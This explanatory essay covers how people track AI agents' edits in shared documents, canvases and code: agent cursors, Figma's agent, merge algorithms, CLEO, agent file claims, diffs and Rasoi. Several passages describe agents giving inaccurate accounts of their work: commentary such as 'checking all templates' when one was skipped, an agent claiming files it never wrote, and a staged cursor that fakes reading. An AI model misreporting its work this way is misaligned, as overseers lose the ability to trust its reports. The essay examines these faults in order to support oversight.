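In Codellaborator, the agent wrote code directly into the file. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that only suggested changes to an essay, as a colleague might in Google Docs. They built three versions of a text editor. In the first, the writer pressed a button to get suggestions. In the second, suggestions appeared instantly while the writer was working. In the third, suggestions also came while the writer was working, but the agent had a cursor that moved to the right place, highlighted the text and typed the suggestion letter by letter.

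To make the agent's cursor look human, the researchers watched eight colleagues act as editors. Most moved their cursors through the text sentence by sentence as they read, and sometimes jumped back or fidgeted. The agent's cursor imitated these movements even when the agent had nothing to suggest. The researchers based the agent's typing speed on measurements of a fast human typist.

Forty-eight people took part, 16 for each version. They spent up to about 25 minutes on an opinion piece about smartphones and filled in questionnaires about the agent. Each then tried the other two versions on shorter pieces and compared them in an interview.

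The cursor made the agent's location clearer, and some writers used this to plan their own work. One writer could see that the agent was changing one section and carried on writing in another. Others found it useful to know what the agent was working on or checking.

The cursor also distracted people, including some who were trying to use it. One writer stopped mid-sentence to see what it would do, and another wanted to wait for it to "say something". The movement made a third lose their train of thought. One felt chased and thought they had to type faster. Writers also described feeling watched, though some of these complaints applied to unrequested suggestions in general. The cursor barely affected others. One noticed it at first and then ignored it completely.

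Writers rated how good a partner the agent seemed in questionnaires. On one scale, the agent averaged 76.3 when it made suggestions only at the press of a button, 64.7 when it made them instantly during writing, and 77.4 when it made them instantly and showed a cursor. The cursor thus appears to have made up for the drop in ratings from unrequested suggestions, but the difference between the versions with and without it was borderline (p = 0.05, in a study that made many comparisons). Nobody tested whether writers with the cursor noticed more of the suggestions or understood them better.

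Yin and colleagues did not build a version that combined the cursor with suggestions on request, because they thought the combination was inconsistent with showing effort over time. So the study did not test a cursor for an agent that someone has asked to do a job, which is the more common case in team work.

### Figma's canvas agent

Figma, whose design program lets many people work on one canvas, announced an agent for that canvas on 20 May 2026. The company planned to release it as a beta over the following weeks, according to Design Compass' *Figma Unveils AI Agent Inside Canvas* (2026). Figma's press release, reposted in Washinmura's *Figma Integrates AI Agents into Multiplayer Canvas* (2026), states that people and agents can work on the same canvas at the same time and build on each other's work as it happens. One user can run several agents in parallel threads.

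When a user clicks on a screen in Figma, a star appears beside it that lets them ask for changes in ordinary language, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Figma’s new agentic design tool is like getting an ultra-fast coworker*. Different users can run their own agents at the same time. The Next Web's *Figma builds its own AI assistant that can design alongside you* describes users watching the agent produce a design on the canvas in real time, and heise online's *Figma expands screen design app with AI agent* reports that Figma says teams can track the changes. The agent moved to open beta in June. By then, users could also ask it to make reusable plugins, such as one that builds dashboard layouts, according to Design Compass' *Figma Design Agent Upgrade* (2026).

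The press release mentions no cursor, avatar or status sign for the agent, though the product may have one. In the announcement, people follow the agent's work by seeing the design appear, which is feedthrough. That may be enough for the person who wrote the request and is waiting for the result. But a teammate elsewhere on the canvas sees new screens appear and has to work out which agent made them and whether it has finished. CLEO, the research agent that Son and colleagues built for Figma, does show its position on the canvas.

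### Is a staged signal still evidence?

The main objection to agent cursors is that their movement is added for viewers, whereas a person's cursor moves as a by-product of working. A designer has to move the pointer to drag a box across the canvas, but an agent's cursor can move around a page while the agent does nothing, or stay still while the agent rewrites another file.

In the essay editor, for example, the software sent the model the whole text, divided into paragraphs, and the model returned suggestions. Nothing in that exchange matched the sentence-by-sentence "reading" that the cursor showed. One of the writers realized this and remarked that the version without a cursor was surely reading the entire text as well.

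Another writer correctly concluded from the same cursor that the agent was making changes in a particular section, since a suggestion did appear where the cursor typed. But the writer also wrongly believed that the cursor showed where the agent was reviewing the text. The same mistake could do harm in the online shop from the previous section. If a cursor that only imitated reading had moved across the twelfth reply template, which the agent never opened, the help-desk lead would have had good reason to think that the agent had checked it.

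Making an agent appear to put in effort may also lead people to trust it more than they should. One of the writers was much more receptive to suggestions when the agent seemed to put effort into them, and said that edits made without apparent effort would make them a bit angry. But the cursor's slow typing was an animation and didn't indicate how good the suggestion was.

People also stage their work for each other, so staging alone can't be the problem. *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992) examines the tacit practices that staff in London Underground control rooms used to keep each other informed. The line controller works beside an information assistant. According to AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of related work by the same researchers, the two overhear each other's calls, infer what is happening on the line and make their own calls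 accordingly, often without speaking to each other directly. Controllers also talked aloud as they worked, apparently to nobody, so that others could overhear. This was an example of the displaying in Schmidt's description of awareness as "displaying and monitoring".

The controller's remarks were still good evidence, for reasons that may not apply to an agent's running commentary. The controller was doing the work while describing it, and the assistant could check each remark against the line diagram in front of them both. The assistant also knew the job well enough to notice when a remark didn't fit. A language model can write "checking all the reply templates" and then open only eleven of the twelve, and a teammate who sees only the commentary has nothing to check it against.

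The assistant could listen to the controller while looking at something else, but a person who is writing has to stop reading their own text to read the agent's commentary. Codellaborator's thought bubble takes only a glance, so it is closer to a controller's mutter than a full chat message is. But a short label can mislead. The bubble displayed "Program executing..." while the agent was analysing the program's output, so a user could reasonably have waited for a run that had already finished.

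A staged signal is good evidence of what an agent is doing if the signal would have been different had the agent been doing something else. We can measure this by dividing how often the signal appears during an activity by how often it appears otherwise. If a cursor is on a paragraph 95% of the time when the agent is editing it and 5% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 19, so seeing the cursor there multiplies the odds that the agent is editing the paragraph by 19. A cursor that moves at random is equally likely to be there in both cases, so its ratio is 1 and seeing it doesn't change the odds.

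A human cursor has a high ratio because the hand that moves it also does the work. Designers can link an agent's cursor to its work in a similar way by having software set the cursor's position from the tool call that makes the edit. The table applies this test to several signs.

| Sign | What triggers it | What a teammate can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar | Code that runs when the task starts and ends | A run has started and has neither ended nor timed out |
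| Cursor at the place of an edit | The tool call that makes the edit | The agent is changing this place |
| "Running tests" | The start of a test run in the log | The tests are running, though they may fail |
| "Checking all templates" | The model writes the sentence | The model produced this description, which may be wrong |
| Cursor that moves as if reading | A timer and random choices | Nothing about what the agent has read |

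While the model is computing, the software usually has no location to show. An accurate display would leave the cursor at the last edit, or remove it, and show only that the agent is working. This would also stop the fidgeting that some writers found distracting. But it might weaken the sense of having a partner, since Yin and colleagues tested the real and imitation movements together, and the imitation ones may have contributed to that sense.

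### What if the edits are too fast to watch?

Even a cursor that shows the agent's real position has trouble keeping up with fast edits. Suppose the shop's agent changes eleven reply templates with one bulk command that takes half a second. A service that sends an update every 80 milliseconds can report about six cursor positions in that time, so it would miss roughly five of the templates. The animation would then draw a smooth path between the reported positions, as if the cursor had travelled across the screen. A teammate could tell only that the agent did something to the templates, which a line of text such as "11 templates changed" would convey better.

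One remedy is to slow the agent down, as both experiments did by showing text as if someone were typing it. This gives people time to see where a change is happening and perhaps object before it is complete. But a pace that people can follow is very slow for an agent. A typical task produces about 3,200 words, by the Anthropic figure quoted earlier. If all of them went into a document at 90 words a minute, which is brisk for a human typist, a teammate would have to watch for about 36 minutes. Even a human pace may still feel uncomfortable. One of the essay writers compared themselves unfavourably with the agent because it typed and moved its cursor so fast.

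For edits to shared text, a slowed display is safer if the agent really writes one letter at a time. The document then matches what people see, although everyone has to work around half-finished sentences. If the software instead makes the whole edit at once and then plays an animation, the screen lags behind the document, and a person may start correcting a sentence that no longer exists.

Pu and colleagues recommend presenting generated code gradually in meaningful segments, rather than letter by letter, so that users have time to understand each one. Their students had been tempted to accept code that looked convincing and move on. For the refund policy, this would mean showing the new 14-day period first and then, after a pause, the clause that applies it to existing orders. The recommendation is based on what the students said and did, and the experiment did not compare gradual with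 immediate presentation.

The same researchers also advise making signs more prominent for more important changes. One student thought a red underline was enough for a corrected syntax error, but the students expected the agent to be clearly visible when it was about to edit their code. By this rule, a slow, visible edit makes sense for the refund clause but not for eleven nearly identical templates.

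Another option is to let the agent work at full speed and then replay its edits at a pace the viewer chooses. Because awareness data has no history, the replay has to use recorded edits instead of old cursor positions, which makes it more trustworthy than an invented live display. Viewers can also skip the templates and stop at the clause. Neither experiment tested replay, and it makes people watch a sequence of changes when they may only want to know the result.

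A mark that stays on the changed text takes less attention to follow. Codellaborator's purple highlight lasted five seconds, which is long enough only for someone already looking at the right lines. A highlight that remained until each person had seen it would work at any editing speed.

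## What happens when people and agents edit the same thing at once?

When a person and an agent are typing in the same paragraph, the editing software has to combine their edits before it can highlight any changes. It usually does this immediately, without asking anyone, and the result can be a sentence that neither of them wrote. The agent also has to track what the person is doing, because otherwise it may treat the person's edit as a mistake and undo it.

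### How an editor merges two edits

The research lab Ink & Switch gives an example in its account of Peritext, a method for merging formatted text. Alice and Bob each have a copy of the sentence "The fox jumped." Alice changes hers to "The quick fox jumped." Before he sees her edit, Bob changes his to "The fox jumped over the dog." The merged sentence should be "The quick fox jumped over the dog."

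A program that recorded edits only by position would get this wrong. Bob inserted his words after the fourteenth character, but in Alice's copy that character is now the space after "fox", so she would see "The quick fox over the dogjumped." Google Docs avoids this with *operational transformation*, which adjusts the position of each edit to allow for other people's edits. Here it would add six to Bob's position, the length of "quick" and its space.

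The other common method is a *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT. Made by Evan's *CRDT text buffer* (2024) describes a version in which every character gets a unique identifier that includes which copy of the document it came from. Bob's edit then means "insert this after that particular *d*", however far the *d* has moved. Yjs, the library behind many shared editors, takes a similar approach. CRDTs guarantee that any two copies that have received the same edits will be identical, even if the edits arrived in a different order.

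### What the merge does not check

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the text makes sense. If two people insert "ab" and "AB" between the letters X and Y at the same time, one early CRDT can produce "XaAbBY" on both screens, as *Real Differences between OT and CRDT for Co-Editors* (2018) shows. The problem is worse for whole paragraphs, which agents often insert. *OpSets* (2018) points out that someone would probably have to delete the jumble and start again. *The Art of the Fugue* (2023) finds that almost all the algorithms it surveys can mix text this way, and introduces two new algorithms that largely keep each person's passage in one piece.

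Edits can conflict even when a merge keeps all of them intact. Suppose the manager's agent at the online shop replaces "30" with "14" in the refund policy just as the lawyer replaces it with "21". The merge deletes "30" and keeps both new numbers, so the refund period becomes 1421 days. Ink & Switch describes a similar problem in Markdown, a plain-text format in which # marks a main heading. If two people each add a # to the same line, they get ##, which marks a subheading.

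A reader can notice that "1421" looks wrong. A contradiction between two separate passages is harder to spot. If the agent changes the period at the top of the policy while the lawyer adds a clause further down that assumes 30 days, the two passages conflict, but each sentence reads fine by itself.

In code, the same problem can stop a program from working. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), which describes a system for coding agents that share files, gives the example of two agents that insert incompatible versions of a function at the same point. Both versions survive the merge, and the program no longer compiles. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), which describes a similar system, inspected 60 of 600 runs and estimated that 5–10% contained conflicts in meaning, such as duplicate declarations. But the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average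 to 5–10%, so the true rate is unclear.

Software can catch some of these errors. In *A Stable Lossless Syntax Tree for Real-Time Collaborative Programming*, Freudenthaler and Göschka propose sharing a change only once the code is grammatically valid. In their tests, at least 95% of changes to small and medium files arrived within a second, though some changes to large JavaScript files took nearly three seconds. Their method would hold back a change with a missing bracket, but not one that set a refund period to 1421 days, because that code is grammatically valid.

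Merging edits live spares people the nuisance of resolving conflicts, but it also removes a warning that two parties have changed the same thing. Developers who work on separate branches still get that warning. When two branches change the same lines, Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, stops the merge and someone has to choose what to keep. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging more than 107,000 pull requests by AI agents and found such conflicts in 27.67% of them. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, looked at pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. Pairs from different agents were rare, but 41.7% of them conflicted.

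People in a live editor therefore depend on feedthrough, which means they have to notice from the changed text that something is wrong. Ink & Switch suggests that an editor could merge automatically but mark the places where edits collided, so a person can review them. The editor could easily mark "1421", but it would not mark the clause further down the policy, because nobody else edited that clause.

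### Designers who wanted to join in

Two studies by Son and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how people work alongside an agent. In the first, ten professional designers used an agent that worked in Figma through individual operations, such as creating a frame or adding a shadow. They spoke their requests and clicked on objects to show what they meant. A small character floated over the part of the canvas where the agent was working and displayed short progress messages. Each designer had 15 minutes to make one section of a web page and 25 minutes to make a whole page.

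All ten said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Before it finished, five saw that it had misunderstood the task, and four realised that their own instructions had been unclear. "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening," one said. Another saw the direction the agent was taking with the top of the page and looked for reference images for the next section.

Watching also made the designers want to take part. They wanted to copy unfinished pieces into their own designs, or show the agent a change by making it themselves. But the agent tracked changes to the canvas as a whole and couldn't tell which were its own, so it sometimes misinterpreted or reverted a designer's edit. Designers who experienced this avoided stepping in again and saved their ideas for the interview. Six of the ten also said they had already learned from using other agents not to interrupt.

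### How CLEO separates a person's edits from its own

For the second study, Son and colleagues built CLEO, which uses a language model to work out who changed what. It does this in three steps:

- When a new request arrives, CLEO compares the current canvas with the canvas at the end of its last run. It was idle in between, so it attributes every difference to the user.
- During a run, it compares the results of its own operations with what is on the canvas afterwards. If it made a blue button and the button is now green, the user must have changed the colour.
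- It then decides whether the user's changes call for a new plan. By default, it keeps the old one unless the user has contradicted its general direction.

CLEO also has instructions not to delete or revert anything the user has changed unless the user asks, and not to redo tasks the user has finished. Designers could stop it or give it more spoken instructions while it worked.

Twelve professional designers used CLEO for a 30-minute task and a 40-minute task. After a day's gap, they watched clips of their sessions and explained what they had done and why. Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns, each running from a request to the end of the agent's work on it. A turn could include several kinds of behavior, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

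| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70.20% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Worked concurrently with it | 33.73% |
| Gave it further instructions or a new task | 26.67% |
| Stopped it | 7.06% |

Concurrent work took five forms. Designers edited the same object as CLEO, completed a task it had not reached yet, made a change to show it what they wanted, copied parts of its unfinished work to use elsewhere, or duplicated the whole piece and developed the copy themselves. In the last two forms, the designer and CLEO had separate copies. Son and colleagues don't report how often each form occurred, so the 33.73% (86 turns) measures only how often designers contributed during a run. They may have edited the same object as CLEO much less often.

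### What made designers step in, and how

The designers always watched before they stepped in. Son and colleagues identified six triggers:

| Trigger | Share of turns | How designers responded |
|---|---|---|
| The unfinished work gave them an idea | 4.31% | Worked concurrently |
| They wanted to see or use the result sooner | 14.51% | Worked concurrently |
| The design was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Worked concurrently |
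| CLEO had interpreted the task in a way they didn't intend | 10.59% | Worked concurrently, gave instructions or stopped it |
| The quality had fallen too low | 15.29% | Worked concurrently, gave instructions or stopped it |
| They thought of a new task for CLEO | 15.29% | Gave instructions or stopped it |

Only two of the six are about the agent doing badly. A more capable agent would give people fewer errors to correct, but they would still get ideas from its unfinished work and want to handle details themselves. But if it finished almost instantly, they would have no time to join in and could only review the result.

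Four "enabling factors" influenced what a designer did next. The first was whether they already had a sense of what CLEO could do. Those without one often watched the agent from start to finish, even when they saw something they might have changed. The second was how important their own work was. Designers with urgent work left the agent alone and came back to watch as that work became less pressing. The third was whether a change was easier to make or to describe. For example, designers tended to adjust spacing by hand. They stopped the agent when they weren't sure how to intervene. The last was what they expected to happen. They worked alongside CLEO if they thought this would succeed, gave it spoken guidance if they thought it would understand, and stopped it if they thought the task was beyond it.

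This last factor fits the first study, where people had seen their edits disappear and had little reason to expect another to survive. But the two studies don't show that CLEO's tracking of edits caused the difference. They involved different designers and tasks, CLEO had other new controls, and nobody measured how often it attributed a change correctly.

Son and colleagues draw five design implications, which they have not yet tested:

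- Agents should show individual operations when the stakes are high and larger milestones when people mainly want to get on with other work.
- They should work out the scope of an edit. A new button colour might apply to one button or to all of them, and a duplicated design may be separate work that the agent should leave alone.
- They could pause between operations when a person's view and cursor suggest that the person is about to step in.
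- People could drag the agent's character to an object to ask for attention there, or move it away to ask it to work elsewhere.
- Agents could learn from repeated behavior when to offer help, such as by offering colour variations to someone who often delegates them.

In workspace awareness terms, the third idea has the agent pick up a person's consequential communication, while the fourth lets the person use intentional communication. Dragging the character is probably safer, because people hover over objects for many reasons. The study found that people watch for long periods to learn what the agent can do or to time their own work.

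### Why awareness has to run both ways

Gutwin and Greenberg's framework is about a person's understanding of someone else's activity. In the KAIST studies, the agent needed this understanding too. The designers in the first study could see the agent's activity, but the agent wasn't aware of theirs, and its mistakes discouraged them from using what they saw.

CLEO attributes any edit the agent did not make to the person. This is reasonable for one designer and one agent. In the shop, it would group the lawyer's and the billing engineer's changes together as "user modifications", and probably include any second agent's edits too. The method is also less reliable for nested objects, because the canvas description details only the top level.

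In an editor built on a CRDT, each character's identifier shows which copy of the document it came from. If the agent has its own copy, the editor can look up who inserted a word without using a language model to guess. If the agent types through the manager's open session, both share the same identifiers and the editor can't tell them apart, just as it couldn't if the agent had borrowed the manager's login.

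Once an agent knows who made an edit, it still has to decide how to respond. CLEO's rule is to leave the person's edit alone. If the help-desk lead accidentally pastes the old 30-day wording over a template the agent just corrected, that rule preserves the error. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests coding agents with simulated users who make conflicting edits near where the agent is working. It argues that agents should not accept every user edit or automatically revert user edits. In the template example, the agent could keep the lead's wording and ask whether they meant to go back to 30 days.

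### Can people read the signals that agents send each other?

Agents that share files also have to avoid working on the same part. In CodeCRDT, one agent writes an outline of a program with labelled gaps, and up to five others fill them in without sending each other messages. To claim a gap, an agent writes its identifier beside it in a shared list, waits 50 milliseconds for the copies of the list to synchronise, and reads the entry again. It starts work if its identifier is still there, and tries another gap if another agent's identifier has replaced it. Agents working in parallel were between 21.1% faster and 39.4% slower than agents working in sequence. On the three slowest tasks, working in parallel also produced 82–189% more code, which people would then have to read.

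AgentRoom's agents claim whole files, and can also post messages and look up what the others are doing. Cho and Lee calculate how often agents would collide without claims. If *N* agents each choose one of *K* files at random, the chance that at least two choose the same file is 1 − (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). With five files, this is 20% for two agents and about 81% for four.

They tested the system on tasks such as building a financial ledger, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. On the ledger, a single agent averaged 0.544, two agents with merged files but no coordination averaged 0.575, and two agents with the full system averaged 0.669. Merging alone therefore added little. It is unclear how much the claim and message tools helped, because a version with the same instructions but no tools scored 0.588 in only seven runs, and the gap between that score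 and the full system's could be chance.

People can read the agents' messages, which are in plain English with labels such as "CLAIMING" and "DONE". One run with four agents produced only 14 messages. In one message, an agent apologised for fixing a line in a teammate's file. Claims are also better evidence of what an agent is doing than a cursor that imitates reading, because the agents depend on them. When the software refuses a claim, the agent is supposed to choose another file.

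The messages are a less reliable record of who did what. In the four-agent run, an agent that called itself Developer-3 listed five files as its "final claims". Almost five minutes later it had not created the transactions file, so another agent announced that it would write that file. A third agent reported finishing two more of the five. Someone who read only the claims would have credited Developer-3 with all five files.

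Across 65 runs, an average of 11% of the changed files had no claim from any agent. Cho and Lee also couldn't tell which agent had edited a file that another had claimed, because the archive didn't record authorship. Enforcing claims more strictly might make the record more complete but the work worse. Runs with unclaimed edits scored slightly higher on average, and Cho and Lee suggest that such an edit often unblocks other agents.

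A claim also leaves out most of what a colleague needs to know. From "Claiming the refund policy", the lawyer can tell where the agent will be working but not that it intends to change the rule for existing orders. Other agents can find out by rereading the file in seconds, but a person needs a sentence explaining the purpose of the edit. CodeCRDT comes closer to providing one because each gap in the outline has a description. Its editor also shows the agents' coloured cursors beside the code. Neither study had people edit alongside the agents or tested whether people could follow the work from these signals.

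People could also add claims to the same list. The help-desk lead who wanted the templates left alone until Friday could claim them, and the software would refuse the agent's request whether or not the agent had read the note. But a method that suits agents may not suit people. *Real Time Groupware as a Distributed System* (1994) warned that designers can't simply transfer methods such as locking from ordinary computer systems, because people are part of the system too. A refused claim uses up one of an agent's tool calls, but it will be much more annoying to a person who is halfway through a sentence. Few people would register a claim before correcting a typo, so for small edits the editor could treat a person's cursor as a temporary claim on the paragraph and make the agent wait until the cursor has moved on.

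## How can someone who was away see what an agent changed?

Most team members find an agent's changes afterwards, when live signals no longer help, as the shop's lawyer does on Wednesday morning. Change awareness is a person's knowledge of what has changed in shared work since they last looked. Tam and Greenberg (2006) describe what it involves in *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*.

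One example comes from Canmore, a small town in Canada. The town's administrative office and a group of property developers were sending a subdivision plan back and forth, with changes each time. In one version, the developers added a gate across the main entrance. The gate was a tiny mark on a complex drawing with many other changes, and the office approved the plan without key staff noticing it. The town found out after the gate was built, and the dispute reached the front page of the local paper. The developers said they had hidden nothing and had told a member of staff.

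### Six questions and three views

Someone who returns to shared work first wants to know whether anything has changed. Tam and Greenberg argue that software should make this very easy to find out. In TeamWave Workplace, a commercial system of virtual rooms, people had to log in, go to a room and look around to see what had changed. They did this too rarely, and missed changes even when they looked. They became reluctant to leave anything urgent in a room because others might see it too late.

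If something has changed, the reader can ask where, who, what, how, when and why. These questions largely overlap with Gutwin and Greenberg's elements about the past, but Tam and Greenberg add several distinctions that matter for agents:

- Readership history records who has seen a change, as well as who made it.
- Process history gives the steps that led from the old state to the new one, while outcome history gives only the difference between them. A graphic artist who wants to learn a technique needs the process. A newspaper editor with an article to check needs only the outcome.
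- Cognitive history is a reasoned reconstruction of the plan behind a change. Motivational history is what actually prompted it, which may have been an impulse.

An agent's session log is its process history, and a diff is the outcome history. The reasons for a change are harder to record. In 2006 it seemed that people would have to write most of them down, because computers lacked the intelligence to do so. A language model can now write a reason for every edit, but that reason is cognitive history at best. A fluent explanation of why the 14-day rule covers existing orders doesn't establish that the agent considered those orders when it made the edit.

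Readers can also approach each question by starting from an object (an artifact-based view), a colleague (a person-based view), or a place (a workspace-based view). Here is how each view works for the refund change.

| View | Question in the shop | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The lawyer asks what has happened to the policy. | The policy's history doesn't mention the code or the templates. |
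| Person | The manager asks what the agent did on Tuesday. | Its work appears under three different names. |
| Workspace | The help-desk lead asks what changed among the templates. | Two other automations also edit them as helpdesk-bot. |

Agents weaken the person-based view most, because a search for the agent's name finds only the commit. A fourth view, organized by run, would fix this by grouping everything that changed because of one request. The original framework didn't need this view because people don't work in runs.

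The right starting version for a comparison also depends on when each reader last looked. Suppose the agent saved the policy four times on Tuesday. The lawyer last read it on Monday and needs to see the changes from all four saves, but a comparison with the previous version shows only those from the last save. The accountant may have last read it in March. Editing software that recorded each person's last visit could start the comparison from the version that person last saw.

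Tam and Greenberg developed the framework after working on PastDraw, a drawing program that coloured each changed object by author, labelled the changes and could replay them as an animation. They sensed that something was wrong with the program but couldn't say what, and stopped work on it. When they checked PastDraw against the framework, they found that it covered most of the elements only partly. Its replay made viewers watch trivial edits and did not show who had made each one. They did not test whether people notice more when software provides answers to all six questions.

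### Marks on the document itself

In 1992 Hill, Hollan and colleagues proposed *edit wear*, which lets readers see where a document has been heavily edited without opening its history. It marks those places in the scroll bar beside the text, much as wear on a book shows where people have opened it.

In two controlled experiments in *Revisiting Read Wear* (Alexander, Cockburn and colleagues, 2008), marks in the scroll bar helped people return faster to places they had already visited. That is encouraging, but someone who was away is looking for a place they have never seen.

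Edit wear also measures the amount of editing, not its importance. When people keep rewriting a paragraph, they often find it difficult or disagree about it. But an agent may rewrite a paragraph six times in a minute while correcting its own formatting, leaving a heavy mark on unimportant text. Changing "30" to "14" takes one edit and would leave a faint mark, even if the number is important. Counting each agent run as a single edit would remove some of this distortion.

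### How a computer finds the differences

Most diffs treat a file as a list of lines. *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations* (Myers, 1986) describes the task as finding the shortest script of deletions and insertions that turns the old list into the new one. This is equivalent to finding the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of lines, not necessarily adjacent, that both versions contain in the same order. The script deletes the old file's other lines and inserts the new file's other lines. If the old file has *N* lines, the new one has *M* and the series has *L*, the shortest script has *D* = *N* + *M* − 2*L* edits.

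The edit script can be found on a grid with the old lines along the top and the new lines down the side. A step right deletes an old line, a step down inserts a new one, and a diagonal step keeps a line that is identical in both versions. The diff is the route from the top left corner to the bottom right corner with the fewest deletions and insertions. Myers' algorithm goes as far as it can with no edits, then with one, then with two, taking every available diagonal step, until a route reaches the bottom right corner. It is fast when the two versions are similar. Git's *diff-algorithm-option* documentation lists this as the default method, and Git normally prints three unchanged lines around each change.

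The method finds a shortest description of the difference, which may not be what the writer did. Take a policy with three lines:

- A: Refunds are free of charge.
- B: Customers have 30 days.
- C: Items must be unused.

If the agent moves B to the end, the order changes from A, B, C to A, C, B. The longest common subsequence has two lines, so the shortest script has 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 edits, but two scripts have that length. One deletes B and inserts it after C. The other deletes C and inserts it before B, which makes it look as if the agent moved C, the sentence about unused items.

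### What a line diff shows badly

Moved text gets harder to follow as the blocks get longer. In *BDiff*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example from Black, a Python code formatter. A developer moved a three-line block inside one condition and copied it into another, but Git shows four deleted lines followed by thirteen added ones, so readers have to work out the move and the copy themselves. The BDiff program looks for moved and copied blocks. On 2,997 real changes, its lists of edits were on average at least 28% shorter than those of other text-based tools. It looks only within one file, so a clause that an agent moves from the refund policy to the terms of sale would still appear as a deletion in one and an addition in the other. Lu and colleagues also tried using language models to compare versions and found them unreliable and too slow.

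Renaming something can also hide a change in what the code does. If the agent changes the name "refund_days" to "return_window" throughout the billing code, every line that uses the name appears as a deletion and an addition. Perhaps 60 lines change in this way, and on one of them the agent has also replaced "at most" with "less than". The engineer has to find that line among 59 others where only the name changed.

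Formatting can make a comparison show too many differences or too few. If someone re-wraps a paragraph to a new width, nearly every line may change although the words are the same. Many tools have a setting to ignore spaces, but in Python the spaces at the start of a line determine which condition it belongs to, so this setting can hide a real change. A plain-text comparison also misses changes in appearance, such as an agent turning a warning pale grey.

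A spreadsheet shows values but not the formulas that produce them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), eight people used an Excel agent to calculate the cost of restocking a food warehouse. The agent worked in steps and highlighted the cells it affected. Four people said the highlighting did not reveal the logic behind the new values. They could click on a cell to read its formula, but not on every cell in a large range. The shop's accountant would have this problem with the refund forecast. If the agent changes one assumption and 2,000 cells recalculate, highlighting every changed value marks 2,001 cells instead of just the one the agent typed in.

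Sabouri and colleagues then built PISTA, an agent that shows the formula and the cells involved at each step and waits before continuing. After a study with 16 people, they concluded that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. They report that participants caught errors a later review would have missed. This is a serious objection to relying on diffs of any kind, but PISTA helps only the person sitting with the agent. The shop's other four members can't attend every run, so they still need something to read on Wednesday.

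### One changed line

Some effects fall on parts of the work that did not change. Suppose this is the whole diff of the shop's billing code:

```
- REFUND_DAYS = 30
+ REFUND_DAYS = 14
```

Another file contains the refund check, which the agent did not edit:

```
def can_refund(order, today):
    return (today - order.paid_on).days <= REFUND_DAYS
```

A customer who paid 20 days ago can get a refund before the merge but not after it. If the shop has 900 orders between 15 and 30 days old, the one-line change makes all of them ineligible for a refund. The diff does not show this effect on existing orders, because the code that applies the limit to them has not changed. To see it, the engineer needs a list of every place that uses the changed number, which a code editor can usually find.

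According to the 2026 paper *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, reviewers can often tell from the lines in front of them whether code will be easy to maintain, but they have to understand the whole change to find faults in what it does. For the refund check, the engineer also has to read code outside the change.

Larger changes make this harder. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) argues that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the volume of code that AI produces. It proposes an overview that shows what a change was meant to do, how far the agent departed from that, and which places most need a person's attention. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This may be because AI-generated code is harder to judge, though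 the two kinds of code may also differ in other ways.

### Rasoi, a diff of the architecture

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares maps of a codebase instead of lines of code. Each map shows the software's parts as boxes and their connections as arrows. After an agent's edit, Rasoi compares the new map with the previous one, colours what was added, changed or removed, and counts the differences in a legend. Users can move between four levels: the system and the outside services it uses, its large parts, the components within each part, and the code. A developer who asked only for a confirmation email can quickly check whether the agent also changed the payment module.

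Twelve regular users of coding agents tried Rasoi on their own projects for a week, answering questions about their experience every day and in a final interview. One had asked an agent to make an Android accessibility service "more robust". After seeing "-1" in the legend, the participant discovered that the agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked for a web app in cleaner modules but saw no new boxes at any level. The participant suspected a problem, ran the code and found that it was broken. A third found that the agent had failed to update some evaluation scripts, which explained why training seemed to run but the results hardly improved.

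The last two cases involve work the agent did not do, which a line diff can't show. A map includes the unchanged parts, so people can compare them with what they expected. The map also helped people who had been away or had not made the change themselves. One used it after a break to relearn how a web tool fitted together, and another used it to see the overall structure of a collaborator's large pull request before deciding what to read closely. Eight of the twelve agreed that Rasoi was most useful at particular moments rather than throughout their work.

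Ten of the twelve participants said that Rasoi made them more confident in their understanding of the system, and only two said it increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues consider this a good result because Rasoi is meant to help people judge for themselves. But the study did not test whether the confident participants understood more. Each participant worked on a different project, and nobody did the same task with an ordinary diff, so the study can't show that Rasoi is better than an ordinary diff.

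A deeper problem is that the coding agent draws the maps. Developers copy Rasoi's rules into the agent's instructions, and the agent then describes the codebase after each edit. If it misunderstands its own change or leaves out a module, the map will be wrong in the same way. A line diff comes from the files themselves, so it can't contain that mistake. Rasoi's maps are closer to an agent's report than to a diff, and the study did not measure how often they matched the code. A separate program could draw them instead. Until then, a missing box is a good reason to look at the line diff, and an unchanged map is weak evidence that the agent didn't change the code.

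### Separating mixed changes

Agents often do several things in one run. Developers recommend that each commit contain only one task, because mixed commits are harder to understand and undo. If the shop's agent also tidied up some error messages, and half of those edits ended up in the refund commit, the billing engineer has to pick them out by hand to reject them. Software can split mixed commits automatically, but teams differ on what counts as one task, so someone usually has to correct the result.

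Muto, Ueno and Hayashi (2026) built *D-Diff* for these corrections. It shows three versions of a file side by side: before the first commit, between the two commits, and after the second. The engineer moves changes between the commits by editing the middle version. Copying a line into it from the right version puts that change in the first commit, and copying one from the left puts the change in the second. The engineer can also type in the middle version, for instance to split a line that contains parts of both changes.

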